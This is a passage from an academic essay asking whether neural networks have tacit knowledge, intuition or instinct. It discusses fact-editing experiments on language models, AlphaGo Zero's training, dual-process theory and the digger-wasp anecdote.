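Budding's main evidence comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who edited facts inside language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the activations that an answer depends on. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled its representation of the subject until "Seattle" was no longer the likely answer, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Some of the places that did the most to recover the answer were in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name. The MLP is the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately.

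They took this to mean that an MLP works like a memory with keys and values. The key stands for the Space Needle, and the value carries properties such as its location. If a weight matrix $W$ turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$, then one can rewrite a fact by replacing the matrix with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

Here $k^*$ is the key for "Eiffel Tower", $v^*$ is a value chosen to make the model answer "Rome", and $C$ summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. The new matrix maps $k^*$ to exactly $v^*$. Its output for any other key $k$ changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k$, which should be small when $k$ has little in common with $k^*$.

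In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases for the edited prompt and 99.1% for paraphrases. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other sights in Paris, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before any edit. The changes therefore spread to most paraphrases and did limited damage elsewhere, which is roughly the pattern in the third column of the table. Budding gives an example in which a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin mentions passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk there.

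These percentages come from a lenient test, since the new city only has to become more probable than the old one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models by having them write out an answer unaided. The success rate across a range of editing methods was 38.5%, whereas earlier evaluations had reported about 96%. Much of the gap arose because the usual tests give the model the correct beginning of the answer while scoring the rest.

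In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that they could edit a fact successfully in layers other than those identified by Meng's tracing method. The strength of a layer's tracing result for a given fact was almost no help in predicting how well an edit there would work. Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a different behaviour in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, after finding that well-chosen edits at random places worked as well as retraining the whole model.

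Davies doesn't require the shared component to be in one place, so Budding can allow that a fact is spread over several layers. A worse problem for her argument is that if an edit works almost anywhere, it may be adding a new shared cause that overrides whatever the model used before. Its success would then show that the *edited* model has one cause for its Eiffel Tower answers, but not whether the original model did. Some of the edit's effect also carries over between prompts automatically, because GPT-J processes text from left to right. Two prompts that both begin "The Eiffel Tower" therefore produce the same key at that point, whatever comes next.

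Better evidence would come from moving activations that the model itself produced, as Lin and colleagues did when they copied the rook pattern from one square to another. In her doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (November 2025), Budding draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation to set stricter criteria for interventions. She assesses two methods by these criteria and still calls the evidence preliminary, which seems fair.

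### Do the changes reach what they imply?

Someone who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also stop expecting to need French to visit it, and stop recommending it for a weekend in Paris. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a language model's knowledge have such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives a man a new son, the son's brothers and sisters should change as well. Across about 5,000 edits, existing editing methods did not consistently make these changes. Putting the new fact in the model's context, without changing its weights, gave the best results.

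In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong, Wu and colleagues got a similar result with questions that need two or more facts. After an edit changed a model's answer to who the British prime minister was, the model could name the new one but often failed to name his spouse.

An edited fact may be more isolated than the original was, because an edit adds one falsehood to a model whose weights still reflect thousands of documents that contradict it. A person who had one memory changed might also say inconsistent things. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that edits spread best between facts for which training would adjust the weights in similar directions. This fits Davies's picture well, since a change spreads where two answers depend on the same weights. Many answers that are related in meaning evidently depend on different weights.

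A second set of experiments avoids the problem, because the facts in them enter the weights through ordinary training. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person is the composer of a piece of music. When asked who had composed the piece, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with real facts. It correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time.

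A fact that works in only one direction would be much easier to explain if the weights contained a link from a subject to its properties than if the fact had a single cause. A phone book sorted by name is similarly little help to someone who has only the number. A model that answers correctly in both directions may have learned two links from two kinds of sentence. Researchers can also create the second link deliberately. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by also training models on text with the order reversed.

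The curse applies to facts in the weights; models can usually work out the reverse when "A is B" is in the context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that models generally drew reversals and simple deductions more flexibly from facts in the context than from facts learned through finetuning. They also improved generalisation from finetuning by having a model spell out such inferences and adding them to the training data. A chain of thought can bring a fact from the weights into the context, where the model can combine it with others. This helps less when the question mentions only B and the model can't retrieve "A is B" from that.

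### Is it knowledge?

Even if a model meets Davies's constraints for the location of the Eiffel Tower, philosophers dispute whether "knowledge" is the right word for its state. Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Beliefs are accessible to consciousness and inferentially integrated, meaning that they combine freely with other beliefs to yield new ones.

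Grammar shows the difference between tacit knowledge and belief. Suppose a linguist's speech depends on a rule R that she has never managed to state. She also believes that if R is a rule of English, her colleague's theory is false. If she believed that R is a rule of English, she would conclude that the theory is false. But whatever makes her speech follow R plays no part in her thinking about the theory, so she may go on defending it.

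Evans made the point by comparing a person with a rat. A rat that avoids a food that once made it ill has a state that produces little besides avoidance. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend, or serve it to an enemy, depending on what she wants and what else she believes.

Judged by inferential integration, a fact stored in a model's weights lies somewhere between tacit knowledge and belief. The model can use the fact across many wordings and in some further inferences, which is more than Evans grants the rat, but it may not be able to use it when a question asks for the fact in reverse. When the same fact is in the context, it behaves much more like a belief. Inferential integration doesn't settle whether a model meets Stich's condition of consciousness or can report on its own states. But it comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it for one fact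 at a time.

Davies's constraints also do not require truth. After a successful edit, one component may cause all of a model's answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the model would meet the constraints as well as it did before. Yet nobody can *know* that the tower is in Rome, because propositional knowledge requires truth as well as a reliable source. Budding is right to set aside whether her notion supports any stronger kind of knowledge, because she is defending a claim about causal structure.

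It is also unclear who must be unable to state the knowledge for it to count as tacit. For Polanyi, it was the person who had the knowledge. But a language model can output the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which is "tacit" only because an outsider can't simply read it off the weights. Chuma and colleagues, some of whom work for the maker of a commercial face-recognition system, describe how outsiders can interpret only part of that system. Anyone can inspect how strongly the parts of its memory agree on a match, but nobody can interpret the numbers into which it first converts a face. A chess network's ability to recognize a good move is closer to Polanyi's examples than a language model's knowledge of geography is.

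### Knowledge that belongs to a group

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks some tacit knowledge isn't inside any one individual. As Chuma and colleagues summarise his view, there are three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but for contingent reasons hasn't been. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, and machines can reproduce it. His usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's knowledge of how to negotiate traffic in a particular city, belongs to a society, and Collins doesn't expect machines to acquire it in the foreseeable future.

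Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, apply the idea of tacit knowledge to research. In a 2014 study, gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had chosen to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field. Their decision relied largely on tacit knowledge that had developed through conversation within a closed group of experts. A language model learns mainly from what people write, and the most important judgements about a new scientific question may not have been written down yet.

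This is a good reason to distrust a model's opinion of last month's fringe paper, but it supports Collins's stronger claim less well. If the problem is that nobody recorded the conversations, recordings might fix it, and the missing knowledge would be relational. To show that it is collective, Collins and Thorne would need to argue that even a complete transcript would leave something out, perhaps the sense of whose doubts count, which a physicist acquires by belonging to the group. That is plausible, but the absence of the conversations from the training data doesn't show it.

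They also discuss the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the game-show host opens another to show that the prize isn't there, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a deliberately dumb variant of the puzzle, but about a year later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to what people had written about the variant in the meantime, or to corrections by hand, not to better reasoning. They then invented a new variant, on which people and models gave very different answers, and predicted that the models would soon match people's answers on this one too.

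Testing the prediction can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the models would also catch up if their reasoning improved. A fairer test would use variants that the researchers keep private, so that nobody can write about them. If newer models still improved on those, public discussion of the particular puzzle couldn't be the reason.

Their point about "overshadowing" is stronger. A well-known puzzle can dominate a model's response so much that the model gives the famous answer even when a small change has made it absurd, such as switching doors in a Monty Hall problem where the doors are made of glass. The model's responses to the original and changed puzzles may well share a cause, as Davies requires, but that cause responds to text that looks like the Monty Hall problem, even when switching makes no sense. A common cause is therefore weak evidence of tacit knowledge until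 we know which pattern it responds to.

### A looser use of "tacit"

Some writers on machine learning use "tacit knowledge" for any skill that a network has learned and nobody can put into words. *TACIT* (Medeiros, 2026) describes a network of about 20 million weights trained on a million pairs of images, each pair showing a maze unsolved and solved. The network turns the unsolved image into the solved one in about ten small steps, each taking one pass through the network. Medeiros calls what it has learned tacit in Polanyi's sense because it is a continuous function that no one can express as rules, is spread over all the weights, and responds to the whole image at once.

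Those features don't satisfy Davies's constraints. BT4's knowledge of how rooks defend is also spread over many weights, yet Lin and colleagues found a pattern in its activations that they could name and move. Medeiros asserts that putting the maze network's knowledge into symbols would always lose something, but he offers no intervention showing which structures produce its solutions. The network might have one mechanism that responds to connected paths, or many local tricks.

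Medeiros offers what he calls empirical evidence of tacit processing. In 20 test mazes, the images contained no detectable part of the solution for the first 68% of the transformation. About a quarter of the path had appeared by 70%, and nearly all of it by 72%. This happened in every maze, and the path appeared along its whole length at the same time. He compares this to a human "eureka" moment after a period of incubation.

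There is a simpler explanation. Training teaches the network to follow a straight blend from one image to the other. A pixel on the solution path starts out white and ends up red, so a fraction $t$ of the way through, its green and blue values should both be about

$$255\,(1-t)$$

At $t = 0.7$ they have fallen to about 77. A measurement that counts a pixel as red only below roughly that level would detect nothing for most of the process, then the entire path at once, at the same moment in every maze. Medeiros reports a faint pink along the whole route in the first few steps. The direction that the network learns to predict is also the same at every point of the blend, so the network has to compute most of the route in its first pass.

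The sudden appearance therefore probably reflects how he measured redness and is poor evidence of incubation. The network's first pass is more interesting, because the network seems to find a route through a maze without visibly tracing one. Medeiros also calls this ability "visual intuition".

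## Is a network's quick answer an intuition?

People call it intuition when a chess master sees a strong move at a glance, and Medeiros uses the word in much the same way for his maze network. Psychologists mostly use it for recognition learned from experience, while many philosophers use it for an experience in which something seems true.

### Recognition and seeming

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses couldn't say at first. But when interviewed about particular cases, they described a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In 2009 the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, used this case to argue that there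 is nothing magical about such judgements.

They adopted a definition by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. Intuition, Simon wrote, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The nurse recognises an infection much as a small child recognises a dog, and neither can list the features they go by.

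Kahneman and Klein also distinguish between two kinds of mental process. System 1 operations are automatic, involuntary and almost effortless, like hearing tension in a familiar voice on the phone. System 2 operations are controlled and effortful and compete for limited attention, like multiplying 17 by 24. System 1 produces intuitive judgements. System 2 can check and overrule them, though people often don't bother.

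Simon's definition fits BT4 fairly well. The chess position is the cue, the weights store information from training, and the network gives a strong move a high probability after a single forward pass. This requires a loose reading of "memory", because the weights don't store past positions individually. Nothing in the definition refers to conscious experience. Kahneman and Klein write that intuitive judgements "come to mind", which describes someone who is aware of the judgement but not of the cues behind it. But that awareness may only be a fact about the people they studied, so the psychologists' concept doesn't clearly require conscious experience.

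The philosopher George Bealer held that you have an intuition when something seems true to you as you consider it. His example was the principle that for every condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell had shown that this principle leads to a contradiction. Bealer knew it was false, but it still seemed true to him, so an intuition can't simply be a belief.

Elijah Chudnoff, in his book *Intuition* (2013), added that an intuition also seems to show you what makes a claim true. One example is the claim that any flat shape with a dent in it can be rounded out into one with a larger area and a shorter boundary. If you picture someone pushing the dent outwards, you not only agree but also seem to see why. Bealer and Chudnoff describe what it is like to have an intuition, so their concept requires phenomenal awareness. Ernest Sosa's account is less demanding.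 He says you have an intuition when understanding a proposition attracts you to accepting it.

A puzzle that Kahneman and Klein discuss shows how both concepts can apply to one judgement. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. A psychologist wants to know how memory produced "10 cents", while Bealer would be more interested in the fact that 10 cents can still seem right after one has done the sum.

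A chess network's first judgement persists in a similar way. If a search refutes the network's top move, the network will still give that move the same probability next time, because its weights haven't changed. But this persistence doesn't show that the move seems good to the network. A stuck compass needle also keeps pointing the same way, and nobody infers that anything seems true to the needle. We can use experiments on moves and text to study recognition, but they can't show that anything seems true to a network.

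### The claim that networks are intuitive

An early claim that machines have intuition was about programs very different from neural networks. In the 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wrote programs that solved puzzles and proved theorems by manipulating symbols according to rules. They announced that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of humans". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, recount this in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They thought researchers of the time had wrongly treated thinking as separate from pattern recognition and more important than it.

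In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) gave pattern recognition a much larger role. He distinguished a conscious rule interpreter from an intuitive processor. The rule interpreter follows instructions that people can put into words, such as laws or the equations of physics. Many people can use such rules and check one another's results, and a novice can follow them with hardly any experience of the task. The intuitive processor handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and most other skilled performance, including an expert's feel for a game.

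Smolensky proposed that the intuitive processor is a neural network whose units stand for features finer than the concepts we consciously use. The network settles on an answer by satisfying many soft constraints at once. Its behaviour can look like rule-following, but any description of it in everyday concepts is only approximate. He thought the rule interpreter runs on the same machinery, where memory and language together produce what looks like step-by-step rule-following. Language models that write out a chain of thought resemble this rule interpreter more closely than any system that existed when he made the proposal in 1988.

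John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence and a leading advocate of the symbolic approach, took the proposal seriously. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, McCarthy (1987) thought it well worth exploring whether symbols alone are insufficient where intuition is important. Smolensky admitted that it was far from clear whether networks could perform high-level cognitive tasks. His hypothesis is about people, so even if human intuition is the work of a neural network, it doesn't follow that every neural network has intuition.

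The Dreyfus brothers linked expertise with networks because of their view of how people become experts. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes a chess beginner who applies rules about isolated features, such as control of the centre. With experience the player notices things that depend on context, such as a weakness on the king's side, and later sees at a glance what a position is about. For a master, the right move "just pops into his head". The brothers saw no reason to think the beginner's rules still play any part in the master's choice, so they expected programs built from experts' rules to perform worse than the experts.

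They were nevertheless pessimistic about networks. A set of examples usually fits many different rules, and a network may learn one that no person would choose. They recount what they call a legend about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network worked well until it was tried on new photographs. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows.

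Dreyfus and Dreyfus also pointed out that two networks could agree on every training example and disagree completely about new cases, whereas human experts tend to agree. They attributed the experts' agreement to similar early instruction, which influences everything they learn later. A network might therefore have to learn a beginner's concepts before learning from experience. They saw no obvious reason in principle why networks couldn't succeed at chess.

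The best-known recent version of the claim comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In his *Banquet speech* (2024), he said that the new AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". His Nobel lecture, two days earlier, was about Boltzmann machines, an early type of network, though *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) places the remark there.

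Hinton's wording is careful in one respect, because a system can model intuition without having any. His contrast with reasoning is less convincing now than when he spoke. Language models trained to reason at length had only just appeared then, and by July 2026 mathematicians had used one to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The contrast now holds, at most, for what a network does in a single pass.

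### How search becomes a first impression

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the company DeepMind published *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, which describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and computes a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win. During training, the program used these outputs to guide 1,600 simulations of possible continuations before each move. It ran more simulations of promising moves, and each move's share of the simulations became a new probability $\pi(a)$. These probabilities were usually better than the network's own.

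When the game had ended with result $z$, training adjusted the weights to lower

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the forecast of the winner, and the other pulls the network's probabilities towards those that the search produced.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, and half the simulations explore it (both figures are invented). The training target for that move becomes 50%. After training, the network will rate the move more highly before any search, both in this position and in similar ones. The next search starts from these improved probabilities and can spend its simulations on more promising lines. Each round of training stores some of what the search worked out step by step in the network's weights.

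With five seconds of search per move, the finished program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. The network alone, always playing the move with the highest probability, reached 3,055. On this scale, a player who is $d$ points weaker than an opponent should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,d/400}}$$

points per game. The gap of 2,130 points comes to about five wins in a million games. Yet the network without search was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, which had needed search to beat the professional player Fan Hui.

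Klein had found a similar division of labour among commanders of firefighting companies. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, a commander usually thought of one plan, imagined how it would turn out, and modified or dropped it if he foresaw a problem. The plan came to him by recognition, but he imagined its outcome deliberately. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, says he can usually feel at once what to do and spends the rest of his time checking.

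Ruoss and colleagues transferred search into a chess network in a single round, whereas AlphaGo Zero had done it in many. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion moves, or about 24 years of computing in total, and the network learned to predict its evaluations. Their title calls this "amortized planning", meaning that the computation is done in advance and spread over all later uses. BT4's more recent puzzle results show how much a network can now do in a single pass.

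Simon's definition concerns how an answer arises now, so a judgement can be intuitive even if it was learned from any amount of past calculation. A grandmaster's feel for a position, for example, comes partly from years of working through variations. Evidence that BT4's single pass itself contains a search would count against calling its choice recognition, and researchers disagree about how far it looks ahead.

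AlphaGo Zero also counts against the Dreyfus brothers' idea that a network might need a beginner's concepts before it learns from experience. Its makers gave it the rules of Go but no human strategic ideas, and it started from random play. The brothers' worry about odd generalisations has held up better. For example, BT4 passed over a mate that it would have chosen if a seemingly irrelevant pawn had not been on the board. It is hard to imagine the pawn affecting a master that much.

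### When does a quick answer deserve trust?

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying bad intuitions and Klein good ones, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly didn't. They name two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid and clear feedback. Nurses and firefighters often meet both conditions, while stock pickers don't, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved it. A stock picker's hunch is still an intuition, since the conditions concern only whether an intuition is trustworthy.

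Go comes close to the ideal. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear result. That result may come only after a couple of hundred moves, but in training like AlphaGo Zero's, search supplies a target for every position.

Even so, a network can learn only from the positions in its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that learned by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, largely by getting it to form a ring of stones that it wrongly treated as safe. A strong amateur learned the strategy and beat KataGo too. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried several defences, but newly trained opponents overcame each one.

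Kahneman and Klein write that a chess master will not meet genuinely new challenges. That may be true of people who play other people, but KataGo did meet new challenges. Kahneman and Klein also observe that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", which means they have skill at some of their tasks and little at others that look similar. This describes KataGo well, and the boundary between what it could and couldn't do lay where no Go player would have thought to look.

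**Next-word prediction** offers even faster feedback, because each word of the training text immediately shows whether the prediction was right. Some text is more regular than other text. The next word after "the capital of France is" is nearly certain, but practice doesn't help predict the digits of a stranger's phone number. A greater difficulty is that the feedback only shows whether the prediction matches what someone wrote, which may be false.

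Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the documents complete a certain sentence with a popular myth and the rest with the truth. If the model gives the myth probability $p$, its average cost is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If 70% of the documents repeat the myth, the ideal predictor gives it 70%, and a user who always takes the likeliest answer will get the myth every time. As a judgement about text, this is highly skilled. Later training by reward can push the model towards the truth, but only where the people or programs that score its answers can recognise the truth themselves.

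Noisy labels can do surprisingly little harm. Suppose radiologists label scans as showing a tumour or not, and get one in five wrong at random. Among scans that look like a particular kind of tumour, 80% have the right label, so the best output is a 0.8 probability of a tumour. The more likely label is then always correct, so with enough examples, a network trained on these labels could in principle be right every time. If the test labels were equally noisy, though, it would appear to score only 80%.

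Kahneman and Klein report a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike the models, the clinicians were inconsistent from case to case.

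Errors that follow a pattern are much worse. If the radiologists regularly overlook one type of tumour, most labels for that type are wrong, and further examples reinforce the mistake. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" when people learn the wrong lessons from experience in it. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who kept correctly sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease he was predicting.

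### Machine intuition in 2026

Some engineers now train intuition as a separate capability. *Bongard*, a company technical report by Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), defines machine intuition as the ability to learn relationships within situations and use them to make direct judgements. Their model takes a description of a situation, such as an online shop's checkout page, along with questions and possible answers, and gives each answer a probability without writing any text. Such products are called System One models, a name the company TypeSafe AI took from Kahneman's System 1.

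By the company's own measurements, the model made the right choice in 78.05% of 23,900 test decisions, ranking fourth among 61 systems. A short request typically took 36 milliseconds. In one stage of training, it learned to treat differently worded versions of a question alike, which raised its accuracy on unfamiliar rewordings from 75.7% to 85.9%. In the last stage, it learned from the outcomes of actions, which the researchers obtained partly by trying the actions in simulated environments. Its accuracy on a fixed set of such problems rose from 50.6% to 64.8%. As in AlphaGo Zero, a program worked out consequences in advance, and the network learned from them to make an immediate judgement.

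These tests measure accuracy, speed and consistency, so they don't distinguish a system that has intuition from a fast classifier. On Simon's definition, there may be no difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) accepts this and counts older text classifiers, such as spam filters, as System 1 models. "Machine intuition" is then a fair but unremarkable description. The name *Bongard* also fits awkwardly, because it refers to visual puzzles in which a hidden rule separates two groups of figures, and people often solve the harder ones by slowly trying one rule after another.

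Roitman puts particular weight on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Kahneman and Klein found that people's confidence is not a reliable guide to their accuracy, and that it often reflects how consistent the evidence is, even when the evidence is poor. A calibrated System One model would therefore differ from human intuition in this respect and be more useful.

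In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) describes a very small network with two pathways, named "intuition" and "deliberation", which both learn to predict how people respond to 64 syllogisms. For example, some people think that a conclusion about artists and chemists follows from "all artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists", although none does. On syllogisms kept out of training, the intuition pathway's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.73, and the deliberation pathway's at 0.82.

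The labels overstate what the pathways do. The two work side by side, and the deliberation pathway doesn't receive the intuition pathway's answer and revise it. Deliberation also has 470 adjustable numbers to intuition's 165, so the result may largely show that a bigger pathway predicts better. The deliberation pathway's lead over an ordinary network, which reached 0.71, was not statistically reliable. Anthony doesn't claim that the pathway reasons as people do, and warns against reading all of dual-process theory into the labels.

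### Do the traits of System 1 belong together?

Recent writers disagree about which system a language model resembles. Rosenbacke and colleagues liken it to System 1, because it works by fast association and has no mechanism for correcting itself. Roitman calls it a "quintessential" System 2 machine, because it produces text one piece at a time and can reason in writing. Both are partly right. They conflict because System 1 combines several traits, and language models have only some of them.

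Psychologists raised the same objection about people. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh argued that there is little evidence that mental processes divide into two types, one unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, and the other conscious, intentional, controllable and inefficient. An experienced typist intends to write a word but isn't conscious of choosing which finger to move. Someone who glances at a billboard reads it without intending to, but is conscious of what it says. Four traits that can each be present or absent give sixteen combinations, and the two-type theory holds only if nearly all processes fall into two of them.

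Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had already offered a reply in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They define the two types by very few features. Type 1 processes run on their own once triggered and don't need working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processes do need it, and they allow people to reason about imagined situations. Speed, bias and other such features are only typical of one type or the other, so an exception doesn't refute the theory. In 2018 Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues replied directly to Melnikoff and Bargh that few dual-process theorists believe in the rigid grouping they criticized.

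The reply saves the theory, but it means we can no longer tell from the label "Type 1" whether a process is fast or error-prone. That matters more for networks than for people. In people, the typical Type 1 traits often occur together, so the label supports a reasonable guess. Nobody has shown that they occur together in networks, and simple arithmetic suggests that they don't.

| Process | Time | Explicit steps | Effort |
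|---|---|---|---|
| A chess master has a first idea | Seconds | No | Little attention |
| A person multiplies 17 by 24 | Often much longer | Yes | A lot of attention |
| A language model immediately answers "408" | Usually under a second | No | About as much computing as any other short answer |
| A language model writes out the multiplication | Seconds | Yes | More computing the more it writes |

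Kahneman and Klein use this multiplication to illustrate System 2, yet a large language model can usually give the answer without writing any steps. Answering quickly also doesn't always make a model prone to error. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave language models new puzzles modelled on the bat-and-ball problem. Among the models before ChatGPT, larger ones gave the tempting wrong answer more often. The ChatGPT models mostly gave the right answer, and they still did well when the researchers kept them from writing out their reasoning.

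Evans and Stanovich's narrower definition is also hard to apply. A language model's context is a little like working memory, since the model can write an intermediate result there and use it later. By that comparison, immediate answers are closer to Type 1 and written reasoning is closer to Type 2. But the model produces each piece of its written reasoning in a single pass, just as it produces an immediate answer.

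## Can learned behaviour be an instinct?

A spider can spin a working web the first time it tries, whereas chess masters develop their intuitions through years of practice. In his chapter on instinct in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that people usually call an action instinctive if we would need experience to perform it but an animal, especially a very young one, performs it without any. They also expect many individuals to perform it in the same way without knowing what it is for. Darwin thought that none of these features was universal, and that even simple animals often use a little judgement.

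William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), gave a shorter version of the usual definition. An animal acts by instinct if its action produces a certain end without the animal foreseeing that end and without having learned the action beforehand. On his account, a broody hen sits on her eggs because it seems to her the obvious thing to do, and she needs no idea of the chicks that will result. James added that in an animal with a memory, an instinct is blind only the first time, so a hen that has already hatched a brood may have some idea of what comes next.

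In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, two founders of ethology, the scientific study of animal behaviour, described a more specific kind of instinct called a fixed action pattern. This is a sequence of movements that members of a species perform in much the same way. A simple feature of the situation triggers the sequence, which then tends to run to completion. If an egg lies outside a greylag goose's nest, the goose stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and rolls it back. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she often keeps drawing her bill back to the nest. But she stops making the small sideways movements that keep an egg on course, so even here only part of the behaviour is fixed.

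BT4's choice of a chess move looks a little like this, but the resemblance tells us little about instinct. The same position always sets off the same computation, which runs through all fifteen layers whatever the position is. Any ordinary program is just as fixed, including one that adds up a shopping bill.

### The wasp that repeats itself

The digger wasp's reputation for fixed routines comes mainly from a story about the genus *Sphex*. In the popular version, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the wasp paralyses a cricket for her young to eat, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside as though to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. One wasp supposedly did this forty times. The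 philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that it misreports the experiments. The French naturalist Henri Fabre described the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also described another colony of the same species whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. Around 1900 George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on several days, and she never repeated the visit more than seven times. Wooldridge's probable source mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

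Later results were just as mixed. In a study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each wasp's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. She thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Another researcher, Walter Teschner, pointed out that some wasps need to go inside to turn round.

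Other parts of a digger wasp's behaviour are flexible. In the 1930s and 1940s, Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a related species that looks after several nests at once. On a morning visit, the wasp inspects the larva and the remaining caterpillars in a nest, and what she finds affects how much food she brings, even the next day. She had no parent to teach her this, since her mother sealed the burrow and left. Since behaviour can be flexible without being taught, and learned behaviour can presumably be rigid, a network's rigid failure on a strange input is no evidence that its behaviour is instinctive.

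### Is "innate" one property?

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published an influential attack on Lorenz's theory of instinct. He argued that the label "instinctive" seems to explain a behaviour while drawing attention away from how it develops. One of his examples was a chick's pecking. The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had reported that the embryo's heartbeat moves its head up and down long before it hatches, and he thought these movements contributed to pecking. Whether or not Kuo was right, calling pecking innate discourages researchers from looking for such causes.

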